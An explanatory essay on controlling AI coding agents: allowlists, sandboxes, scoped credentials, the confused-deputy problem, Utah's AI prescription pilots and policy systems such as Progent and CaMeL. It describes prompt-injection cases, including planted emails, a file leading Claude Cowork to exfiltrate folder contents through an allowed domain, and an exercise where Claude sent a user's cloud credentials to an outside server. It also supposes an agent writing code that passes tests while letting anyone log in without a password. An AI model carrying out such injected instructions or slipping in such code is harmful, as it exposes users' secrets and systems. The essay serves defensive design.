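A code formatter tidies spacing and line breaks without changing what the code does. It alters files, but the developer can undo the changes if the project uses version control, which keeps earlier copies. Anthropic cites a rule allowing code formatters as an example of one narrow enough to keep in auto mode. Of the three actions, running a formatter comes closest to being both useful and safe everywhere. Still, it meets the condition only if the command starts a formatter and the formatter does nothing else, and nobody can confirm both from the command's text.

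*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a command's text can mislead. In its example, a user asks an agent to remove the leftovers of an earlier build and build the program again, and the agent proposes the usual command, `make clean && make`. A file in the project determines what `clean` deletes. It deletes only the build folder in one workspace, but the source code and the project's history in another.

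Wu and colleagues tested this idea on 102 dangerous tasks. In each, a tool that the agent runs for the user destroys or overwrites a file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so a rule based only on the command has to treat the two alike. Their system first runs the command in a sandbox that it can roll back, then shows a separate model what changed. With this system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 35.3 to 94.1% under six existing systems, and only 1.0% of the harmless twins were blocked. Like a safety filter, the system examines the state an action would lead to. It can undo only what happens inside the sandbox, so they cut off outside network access during the trial.

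That restriction rules out a proper trial of the third action. Pushing code means sending changes from the developer's computer to the project's copy on a server. A project usually has several branches. Pushing to a private branch, where one developer works alone, does little more than make a backup. If the changes go to the shared main branch, colleagues will build on them, and in many projects the push automatically releases the new version to customers. The command `git push` doesn't name a branch when used on its own. The destination depends on the branch the developer is on and the project's settings, so the same command can be harmless one time and do damage the next.

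A narrower rule that names the branch and the server would help, but a push to the right branch is still a leak if the changes contain a password or if someone has since made the repository public. Anthropic now has its reviewer model check whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same push "can be routine or an exfiltration depending on where it lands". This check examines the current state before each action, which a fixed list cannot do.

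Anthropic has also changed its rule about where an agent may push code. When it introduced auto mode, it told the reviewer model to let the agent push to its own working branch and to block pushes straight to the main branch. By November 2026, it allowed pushes to any branch of the project by default, including the main one, subject to checks on the content. The reviewer model judges a branch separately if its name, such as "production", indicates that software goes live from it.

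Neither default is obviously wrong. In a one-person project the main branch is as private as any other, while in a large company a careless push to it may interrupt hundreds of people. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 permission systems and five commercial agents, makes the general point that the correct permissions depend on the user and the context. Its example is a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for someone who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

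An allowlist thus gives a guarantee only for actions that are safe in every context. If the harness matches commands correctly, that guarantee is as good as any in control theory. But few such actions exist, and most only read information. An agent limited to them could explain why the tests in auth.ts fail, but it could not fix the file.

The rules that developers want to impose seldom fit this form. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected security rules from 481 public files of standing instructions for Claude Code and checked how many had a counterpart among the product's built-in controls. A control counted only if it covered the same action and target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and who must approve it, without also blocking many safe actions. By the strictest reading, 4.4% of the rules had a counterpart, and by looser ones up to about 16%. "Do not run rails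 credentials" has one because it forbids a particular command. "Never commit secrets or tokens" has none because the built-in controls can match commands and file paths but cannot check what the agent is about to commit for secrets. Yan left out controls that require programming, so a team willing to program them could enforce more rules. The files came from the top of a relevance-ranked search, so the exact percentages matter less than how low they are.

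### How lists loosen in use

An allowlist short enough to be safe interrupts people all day. Saltzer and Schroeder saw an advantage in people quickly noticing when a legitimate action is refused, but people who notice also want the refusals to stop. Saltzer and Schroeder partly anticipated this with another principle, psychological acceptability, which requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly.

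*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that frustrated Codex users sometimes turned off the limits, approved commands they did not understand, or wrote rules that were far too broad. A "sizable minority" of internal users had allowed every command that begins with `python`. One configuration file permanently allowed a command that starts a second Codex agent with no sandbox and no approvals.

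The command `python` starts an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in the Python programming language. Those instructions can do nearly anything the user's account can do. A rule that allows any command beginning with `python` therefore permits an equivalent of almost every action the user left off the list. In Codex, the rule permits even more, because it also lets the command run outside the sandbox.

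This is common outside OpenAI too. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed interpreters, which it considers "essentially equivalent in practice". If those are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule allowed practically any command, but if they are percentages of the people who wrote rules, about half did. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

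Published configurations look much stricter. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) found broad permissions to execute commands in only 2.5% of 2,660 agent setups on GitHub. The two studies counted different things, but part of the gap probably comes from where loose rules are stored. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the new rule in a local settings file, which the user has little reason to share.

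The products also make it easy to add rules at a bad moment, because the offer not to ask again appears in the prompt that is holding up the work. Codex can propose a rule when it asks to run something outside the sandbox, and OpenAI tells users to review the suggested prefix carefully before accepting it. Michael and Roesner note that people who are overwhelmed by prompts often grant too much access.

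When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule that allows all shell commands, arbitrary code run through an interpreter, or package manager commands that run scripts. Anthropic explains that otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the reviewer model. Narrow rules stay in force, and Claude Code restores the broad ones when the user leaves auto mode.

To do this, Anthropic needs a denylist of overly broad rules. Any broad rule its engineers have not thought of stays in force. The company concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete", and its documentation describes one omission. Claude Code's Monitor tool also runs commands through the shell. Before version 2.1.236, auto mode left rules for Monitor in place, so if a user had allowed the whole tool, its commands ran without review.

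## Sandboxes and scoped credentials: limits on what the agent can reach

A sandbox lets the harness run a command such as `make clean` without knowing what it will delete. The operating system blocks any write outside the project folder, whichever program attempts it. The command may still delete source code in the folder, but it can't delete the user's other projects. According to Anthropic, the sandbox's limits therefore still apply even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

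Control theory has a way to state what this achieves. Split the state of the computer into $w$, the contents of the folder the agent may write to, and $e$, everything else. If the sandbox works and there is no network connection, then for every action $a$ that runs inside it,

$$T\big((w, e), a\big) = (w', e).$$

The action may leave the folder in any condition $w'$, but it does not change $e$. The set of states in which $e$ has its original value is therefore forward invariant under every action the agent can take there, including actions nobody foresaw. Other people and programs can still change $e$. A sandbox has this property for all commands because its designers chose a set of states that an operating system can enforce, whereas an allowlist has it only if every command on the list is harmless.

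That set includes unsafe states, including every state in which the agent has ruined the folder. The guarantee is most valuable when the owner could tolerate any condition of the folder, which usually means keeping a recent copy elsewhere.

### Files, network and child processes

By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets shell commands write to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. The commands can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to hide, so the user has to name them. Codex's default mode has similar limits on writing. OpenAI's *Sandbox* also describes a read-only mode, in which Codex needs approval to edit files or run commands.

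Some files inside the writable folder must also be off limits to the agent, because programs outside the sandbox run them or read settings from them. Git can run scripts stored in a hidden part of the project, so an agent that could write such a script could change $e$ when the user next ran git. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to git's scripts, shell startup files in the working folder and its own settings. Codex makes the project's whole `.git` folder read-only, so an ordinary commit cannot finish inside the sandbox. Engineers at both companies had to work out which files to block, so this part of the sandbox depends on a denylist, which doesn't protect any file they missed.

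Network isolation works through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a network environment with no connection of its own, and on macOS the operating system blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks each requested hostname against lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, and in manual use Claude Code prompts the user the first time a command needs a new domain. An administrator can have it block new domains instead of prompting.

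Codex's network access is off by default. OpenAI warns that turning it on does not also turn on the proxy, so a user who changes only that setting gives commands unrestricted network access. With both on, Codex can reach only the outside destinations that a rule allows, and a rule that denies a domain overrides one that allows it.

These proxies control where traffic goes, but by default Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic to inspect its contents. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, and that code written to deceive the hostname check may get past it. OpenAI describes one of its address checks as best-effort and recommends that anyone who expects hostile traffic add a lower-level control.

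Any program that a sandboxed command starts inherits the same limits, including OpenAI's examples of git, package managers and test runners. A sandbox can therefore restrict what `python` does, which an allowlist can't. The interpreter can still carry out any instruction, but it can reach only the files and domains that the sandbox leaves open.

Only the processes that a sandboxed command starts inherit its limits. Claude Code's own tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, as do its connectors to other services. If a user hides a file from sandboxed commands, the Read tool can still open it unless a separate permission rule blocks it. In *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, Plaskett (2026) compared Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Cursor, for the security firm NCC Group. He found that all three provide some way to run a tool outside the sandbox, typically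 with the user's approval, and that Claude Code's command-line version leaves the sandbox off by default. Anthropic says that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary". For wider coverage, it advises running all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own files.

File isolation and network isolation also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, explains that an agent with free network access could send out the user's private keys, while one with free access to files could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

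### OpenAI's network policy

OpenAI described in May 2026 how it runs Codex internally. Its network policy allows destinations that engineers expect Codex to need, blocks some that OpenAI never wants Codex to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The published configuration allows Microsoft's login service and the subdomains of openai.com, and blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text. Web searches use a cache that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

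An unlisted domain would need approval anyway, but people approve things by reflex and reviewer models make mistakes. Explicitly blocking pastebin.com takes the decision away from both. OpenAI puts this block in a file of requirements that users cannot override.

The policy is sensible. A fixed list covers the destinations somebody has already thought of, but the open-ended part of the work still relies on judgement at the approval step.

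### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The standard rule for deciding which files, domains and credentials an agent should have is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The principle therefore applies to an overeager agent as much as to one that an attacker has misled.

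The principle is hard to apply to agents. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent typically has access to all its tools on every task, whether or not it needs them, and that the user who would have to narrow the selection may have no security expertise.

Capabilities are an older tool for the same purpose. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that the ticket's holder may use that object. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces capabilities to a 1966 design in which each computation carried a list of the objects it could use and what it could do with each, such as read a block of memory but not write to it. Capability scoping gives an agent only the tools, credentials and rights that its task needs.

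In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the computer architect Norm Hardy describes a real accident that persuaded him that capabilities were necessary. A company that sold time on shared computers had a compiler, a program that translates source code. It recorded usage statistics in a file in the compiler's own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

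Every check worked as intended. The compiler had authority both from its user and from its own permission, and it had no way to specify which it was using. Hardy considers having the compiler reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. He also points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when someone later gave the compiler permission to write in the directory, and finding the error would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

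With capabilities, the user would have to give the compiler a token that grants access to the output file, instead of typing the file's name. A user with no right to the billing file has no token for it, so they can't make the compiler misuse its own access to that file.

A language agent that holds a user's credentials is in much the same position as the compiler. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) identifies its two masters as the person who installed it and whatever outside content it last retrieved. In OpenAI's test with the planted resignation letter, the author of the planted text had no right to send email for the user, but used the agent's right to do so.

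The user can also be the one who lacks the right. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks a company's agent for everyone's salary. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource, the agent becomes a confused deputy when it acts on a resource for which

$$(\text{user}, \text{resource}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{resource}) \in R.$$

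This version is fairly easy to fix, because the harness can identify the employee and query the database with the employee's rights instead of the agent's. Planted text is harder to handle, because the harness cannot trace a tool call to the passage in the prompt that led to it, so it cannot determine whose rights to apply.

Hardy's remedy does not fully carry over to agents either. A programmer can specify in the compiler's code which capability to use for writing statistics and which for writing debugging output. In an agent, the model chooses which capability to use after reading the user's words and a stranger's in the same prompt. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* notes that classical capability systems trust a program to protect its own credentials and to pass on weaker ones when it delegates. It argues that language agents should not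 be trusted to do this, so software outside the agent has to decide which credentials it gets. A confused agent can then misuse only the authority it has been given.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use the files, credentials and network of its environment. Several products therefore keep credentials elsewhere. The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex provides the secrets a user has configured only during environment setup and removes them before the agent starts.

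The web version of Claude Code goes further by keeping the real GitHub credential outside the sandbox. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with a proxy. When the agent tries to push code, the proxy checks that the push goes to the configured branch before attaching the real credential and forwarding the request to GitHub. Unlike a rule about the text of `git push`, the proxy checks the actual destination, and the agent can't bypass it because the limited credential doesn't work on GitHub directly.

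On the user's own machine, Claude Code can show sandboxed commands a placeholder in place of a password or token. The proxy substitutes the real value when a request goes to an approved host. According to Anthropic, the command never holds the real credential, but its requests still authenticate. This prevents theft of the credential but not its misuse during the run. If the token permits deletion, a request to delete a database will still go through. To prevent that, someone has to issue a token that cannot delete anything.

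### One folder, one domain, one credential

Suppose an agent maintains an online shop's software on a developer's computer. It can read every file on the computer but write only to the project folder, and all its tools run inside the sandbox. The developer has a backup from this morning. At first she gives the agent no network access. Then she allows it to reach one domain, which belongs to the company that hosts the shop. That company also rents storage to anyone who opens an account. Finally, she gives the agent a token with full control of the shop's hosting account.

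| What the agent has | What it can now damage | Guarantee that this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to one folder, no network | The project: it can destroy today's work or put a fault in the code | None yet. The rest of the computer stays unchanged, and no files reach outsiders |
| The same, plus one domain | The secrecy of every file it can read | That private data stays private |
| The same, plus the production token | The live shop, its customers' records and any backups in the same account | That the agent cannot directly change systems outside the developer's computer |

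In the first case, the developer loses at most a day's work if she notices the damage before anyone uses the code. Her files also stay on her machine, except for whatever the harness includes in prompts to the company that runs the model.

Adding the domain turns read access into a possible leak. An outsider with an account at the hosting company could receive anything the agent can read, and restoring a backup can't make a leaked password secret again. The domain also lets in text and programs that may misdirect the agent. With $m$ readable files and $n$ permitted domains, there are up to $m \times n$ pairs of a file to leak and a place to send it. A new domain therefore exposes every readable file, and a newly readable folder is exposed to every permitted domain. Anthropic advises users who expand either file or network access to check that they have not undone a restriction on the other.

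In the second case, the agent can do only what a visitor without an account can do at the hosting company, unless it finds a working credential on the disk, as agents have sometimes done. The third case removes that limit. The operating system still protects the rest of the developer's files, but it doesn't control the hosting company's servers, so the worst outcome depends on the token's permissions. A read-only token would prevent the agent from deleting the customers' records but not from leaking them, because the agent could still read them and send them out through the permitted domain.

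### What sandboxing saves and costs

Sandboxing greatly reduces how often an agent has to ask permission. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that permission prompts fell by 84% in its internal use. It repeated the figure, without a new measurement, in its May 2026 account of containment.

The figure measures interruptions and doesn't directly measure harm. It also predates auto mode, so a user who turns on the sandbox today may see a smaller drop in prompts. Still, the removed prompts probably gave little protection, because users approve them so readily.

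Sandboxes require maintenance because ordinary tools can fail inside them. Anthropic's troubleshooting guide lists many examples. Docker, which runs programs in containers, does not work in the sandbox. Most database drivers cannot connect because they do not use the sandbox's proxy. On macOS, git cannot connect to a server over SSH, a common method, even when the user has allowed the server. Some cloud management tools also fail their security checks on macOS.

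The guide's remedy in these cases is often to exempt the tool, which then runs with the user's full access. The tools that need exemptions include some of the most powerful ones a developer has, such as `terraform`, which can create and destroy cloud servers. Anthropic warns that an exemption is especially broad if the tool runs files from the working folder, since the agent can write those files. A sandbox can therefore loosen as reasonable exceptions accumulate, much as an allowlist does.

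Stronger isolation has other drawbacks. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs its commands in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has chosen. At first the whole agent ran there, and the product was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside. Corporate security teams also complained that the isolation kept their software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

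### Harm inside the boundary

The best evidence for sandboxes comes from cases where nothing else would have helped. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences rely on what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Limits on network access would have blocked the transfer whatever the user wanted, and limits on file access would have kept Claude from reading the credentials.

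That protection does not stop files from leaving through an allowed domain. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in a user's folder could lead Claude Cowork to send other files from the folder to an attacker's account with Anthropic. The product needs to contact Anthropic's own service to work, so that domain was on the allowlist, and the proxy let the files through without any breach of the virtual machine. Anthropic now thinks of each allowed domain as a "capability grant" that permits everything anyone can do through it. For its own domain, the proxy now accepts only requests tied to the user's own session.

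That repair was possible because the legitimate requests had a mark that software could check, but often there is no such mark. An ordinary message to a colleague and one that leaks a secret to the same colleague use the same permitted channel and credential, and differ only in meaning.

A sandbox checks even less of what the agent does inside the folder, because it is meant to let the agent work freely there. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, could lead to "false confidence in the system as a whole". An agent asked to fix the failing tests in auth.ts might write code that passes every test but also lets anyone log in without a password. It could do this without network access, credentials or files outside the project. The developer would then see the tests pass and release the code using her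 own access.

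## Fixed menus of actions and policies written for one task

An agent that can write anything in a project folder has far more possible actions than anyone could check in advance. Designers can make checking easier by restricting the agent to a short list of complete actions, or by writing new limits for each request.

Both ideas are attractive because a standing allowlist can hold only actions that are safe in every state. If the list has to last for only one request, $q$, then only the states that can arise during that request matter. Call these $S_q$. The largest safe list becomes

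$$A_{\max}(q) = \bigcap_{x \in S_q} \{\, a : T(x, a) \in S \,\}.$$

More actions pass the test when there are fewer states to consider. Nobody should give an agent standing permission to send email to any address, but it is reasonable to let it email Alice when the user has asked for an update to be sent to her.

### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the pilot is open to adults, covers only treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne. According to Nolla, the system uses facial images and structured clinical data and can only select from preapproved treatment pathways.

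The patient fills in a questionnaire and photographs their face from five angles. The app then calculates an "acne severity score", according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). Severe or complex cases go to a human doctor.

A closed menu like this puts a ceiling on harm. Let $M$ be the treatments on the menu, $P$ the patients the system accepts, and $H(p, m)$ the harm that treatment $m$ would do to patient $p$. Whatever the AI chooses,

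$$\text{harm from one prescription} \le \max_{p \in P,\; m \in M} H(p, m).$$

The system cannot prescribe an opioid, no matter how badly it misreads a photograph or what the patient types. Because the menu is short, doctors can assess before launch how each treatment could affect an adult with mild or moderate acne. Nolla says it chose acne because treatment is well understood and low-risk.

The weak point is $P$. Doctors can vouch for the menu only for the kind of patient they had in mind, and the app identifies those patients from photographs and their own answers. The control engineer has the same measurement problem. If the app scores severe acne as moderate, or a patient forgets to mention an allergy, the treatment is still on the menu but the doctors' reasoning about it no longer applies.

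The menu also doesn't determine which treatment suits a given patient. The AI makes that judgement, and physicians check it less and less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages in the company's words. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. For up to 500 patients after that, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the final stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation. (ASCO AI in Oncology gives daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third.)

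To move the pilot forward, Nolla must meet the patient counts, reach 95% agreement with physicians, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but the patient groups are small. If 3% of patients had a serious reaction, a group of 100 would still have about a 5% chance of showing none. A group of 500 would have the same chance if the rate were 0.6%. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a bad prescription, so an absence of harm there is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone. The agreement rate is more informative. At exactly 95%, the reviewing physician would disagree with 25 of 500 prescriptions in the second stage, after the patients had received them.

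Nolla has more evidence than the pilot will supply at first. It reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Patients check in weekly, and those who are not improving move to a clinician. For mild acne, a wrong choice is probably tolerable if someone notices it within weeks.

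It would be less tolerable for other drugs, even with a shorter menu. In an earlier Utah pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes this as automating routine, guideline-based renewals. The system decides little beyond whether to renew. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter that every refill requires someone to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions with other drugs, and that patients who keep renewing without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Drug Topics (2026) carried the more specific objection that the system, unlike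 a pharmacist, cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

The board makes a good point. Whether it is safe to repeat a doctor's earlier decision depends on how the patient has changed since then, even though repeating it looks like the safest action available. The menu contains no information about those changes.

Utah has made Nolla's menu hard to extend. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to provide only the services specified in its written proposal, and every party must sign any amendment. By contrast, a coding agent's user can widen an allowlist mid-task with one keystroke. There will still be pressure to extend Nolla's menu, since the company is exploring adding birth control and Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. The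 agreement also bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the system's outputs, which is a reasonable way to handle errors the menu permits.

Nolla can work with a closed menu because its customers all want roughly the same thing. Most users of coding agents or email assistants want different things. The user who wants auth.ts fixed needs an edit that nobody has written yet, so it can't be on any menu.

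### Progent's rules

Researchers have tried generating limits for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request and ordinary code enforces it. The aim is to give the agent only the permissions it needs for the current task.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the tool's arguments, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. For example, a rule might allow the tool that posts to Slack, a workplace messaging service, only when the recipient is alice. Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern.

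When the agent makes a tool call, the code checks the rules for that tool, starting with those that forbid calls. It blocks the call if a forbidding rule matches, and otherwise allows it only if an allowing rule matches. After blocking a call, the code by default sends the agent a message that gives the reason and repeats the user's task, so that the agent can try something else. A rule can also end the run or ask the user. The check doesn't use a language model, so the agent cannot change the result by arguing.

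The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read any outside material. It may revise the policy as the agent learns more. It first decides, without seeing the result, whether the latest tool call could have produced information relevant to the policy. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if the answer is yes.

That second step exposes the model to planted text, so Progent compares the proposal with the policy already in force. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether

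$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

where $P'$ is the proposed policy. If this holds, the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. If $P'$ would allow even one new call, the change is an expansion and needs approval, no matter how many other permissions it removes. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

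In the paper's running example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week".

| What the agent has learned | Proposed change to the policy | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | First policy: search for an email with that sender and subject | No, by default |
| The email says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting to Slack | Yes |
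| The user's Slack name is alice | Allow posts only to alice | No |
| One of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to an outsider | None, or allow sending email if the planted text fools the model | Yes, if the model proposes it |

Even if the planted text fools both the agent and the model that writes the policy, the inbox stays where it is unless someone approves the last expansion of the policy. This guarantee resembles forward invariance, but it bounds the set of permitted calls, not the condition of the user's inbox or bank account. If the first policy was too broad, Progent guarantees only that it won't get broader without approval.

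The solver also can't distinguish a good expansion from a bad one. In the example, the permission needed for the task and the one the attacker wants both originate in emails, and the solver classifies both as expansions. A person or another mechanism has to choose between them. Progent can refuse all expansions, approve all of them, follow preset rules for particular tools, or ask a person.

### What the benchmarks measured

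Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. The benchmark plants an attacker's instructions in material that the agent reads while doing a harmless task. It measures how often the agent finishes the user's task and how often it carries out the attacker's. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent and to write the policies, and allowed certain read-only tools in every task.

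On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defence and 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers report that Progent maintained the agent's success on users' tasks on both benchmarks. A simpler defence, in which a model picks the tools for a task and removes the others, let more attacks succeed on AgentDojo and completed fewer of the users' tasks. It can only allow or withhold a whole tool, so it either blocks something the task needs or leaves the attacker free to choose the tool's arguments.

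In these main tests, the researchers approved every expansion automatically to represent a careless user. This made the tests harder, but it also meant that monotonic confinement contributed nothing to the 1.0% figure, which reflects how well GPT-4o wrote policies for these tasks. Keeping the first policy unchanged throughout gave 2.5%, so most of the protection came from reading the user's request before anything else.

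Refusing all expansions brought the rate slightly below 1.0%, and human review brought it to 0%. The researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address. Real users may do worse, because people readily approve permission prompts. They would at least see fewer prompts, since only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions. People may well read prompts more carefully when they are rare, but these tests do not measure that.

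Progent also helped models that were already hard to hijack. With GPT-4o still writing the policies, it reduced the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. Newer models resist single attempts even better, so the stronger argument for giving them an external policy is that it protects against attackers who keep trying. If a policy has no rule allowing the agent to send email, repeated attempts to make it do so will all fail unless someone approves an expansion of the policy in the meantime.

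The researchers also tried attacks aimed at the policy-writing model itself, with every expansion approved automatically. These raised the success rate only marginally.

There are good reasons to expect weaker results outside a benchmark. AgentDojo's designers chose the tasks, the tools and the attacks. Its tools have clearly labelled arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, which suit Progent's rules. In a command shell, the only argument that matters is the text of the command, and `make clean` is the same text whether it deletes a build folder or the source code. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a software development agent, but still tested it on AgentDojo's tasks and tools. They also say that the rules do not yet cover agents that click on screens.

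The attacks matter even more than the tools. Most injected tasks in a benchmark like this need a tool or an argument that the user's task does not, so a tight policy can block them without blocking the user's task. But two of AgentDojo's travel attacks persuade the agent to book a different, legitimate hotel, so the harmful call has the same form as the correct one. The researchers excluded these attacks from all their experiments, arguing that someone who controls the hotel information could change it directly and that a human could not detect this either. That is a fair reason for leaving them out of a test of permissions, but the 1.0% then excludes a kind of harm that no policy of this type can prevent, and users have no reason to expect attackers to avoid such attacks.

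ASB produced a related failure. Most of the attacks that got through used tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the researchers think a person would struggle to identify them without knowing which tools to trust. When the researchers used that knowledge to write rules by hand, the attack success rate fell to 0%, which shows that someone who already knows which tools are dangerous can write a very effective policy.

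A prompt injection benchmark does not show whether a policy prevents overeager actions, because it counts only harmful acts that an attacker requested.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

Progent lets outside material influence the policy and then checks the changes. Other designs keep that material away from the decision altogether.

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian introduced in 2025, has a language model generate a policy for the current request from trusted context. An attacker who can only plant text in emails or web pages cannot influence that policy. Shi and colleagues object that Conseca relies on a model to generate policies without any deterministic check on them. The objection is fair, but it also applies to Progent's first policy. Progent's solver can only compare a policy with an earlier one, so the quality of the first policy depends entirely on how well the model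 understood the user.

CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, also from 2025, sets the agent's plan in advance as well as its permissions. It derives the plan from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. The plan determines which steps will run and which results each step will use. Material the agent reads later can supply values for these steps but can't add new ones. CaMeL also tracks where data came from and where it goes, so it can stop private information from reaching the wrong place.

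A fixed plan blocks the planted request to forward the inbox. If the user asked only for a summary of recent emails, the plan has no step that sends email, and nothing in the inbox can add one. No solver or approver has to notice the attack. According to Shi and colleagues, however, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal architecture and reduces the agent's usefulness. Progent instead sits between an existing agent and its tools. It is easiest to install as a proxy, but then it can't check tools built into the agent that bypass the proxy.

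Even when a system tracks where data came from, someone must still decide which data to trust. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill that an electrician has emailed. The agent plans to find the bill, read the amount and the account number, and make the payment. A forged bill cannot add a second payment to this plan, but it can supply the forger's account number. A system that tracks data would recognise that the number came from an email and could refuse to pay. It would have to refuse the genuine bill for the same reason, unless the user had already listed the electrician's account or was willing to confirm it. FIDES, another system that tracks data in this way, requires someone to label the data sources in advance, so some of the specification work remains.

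### Requests that do not settle the limits

A plan made before reading anything also works badly when the user asks the agent to act on what it finds, as in the simple case of Alice's email. From the request alone, a planner can include a step to search for the email, but it cannot specify the actions the email asks for until it has read it. The task fails if the plan omits those actions, and if the email is allowed to supply them, untrusted text again determines what the agent does.

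Software repair has the same problem. A policy for the task "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" might reasonably allow the agent to run the tests and edit that one file. If the fault is in another file, the agent needs permission to edit that file too, which nobody could have known to grant in advance. In the notation above, $S_q$ depends on facts the agent discovers only by doing the task.

Shi and colleagues reply that this is why Progent allows expansions, and their results support them. Updating the policy with automatic approval gave better task completion and security than freezing the first policy. Security presumably improved because updates can tighten rules as well as loosen them. They add that fixed policies performed as well as they did because many of the benchmark's user requests clearly define the goal. Open-ended requests often don't, so a fixed policy would probably fall further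 behind an updated one on those tasks.

The harder problem is that the model writing the policy can misread the request. When a user tells an agent to "clean up old branches", that model has the same four words to interpret as the agent. If it misreads them as including branches on the server, it will write a rule that allows the agent to delete those branches, and the code will enforce that rule. Using a separate model for the policy helps only when the two models make different mistakes, and the main Progent tests used the same model for both roles.

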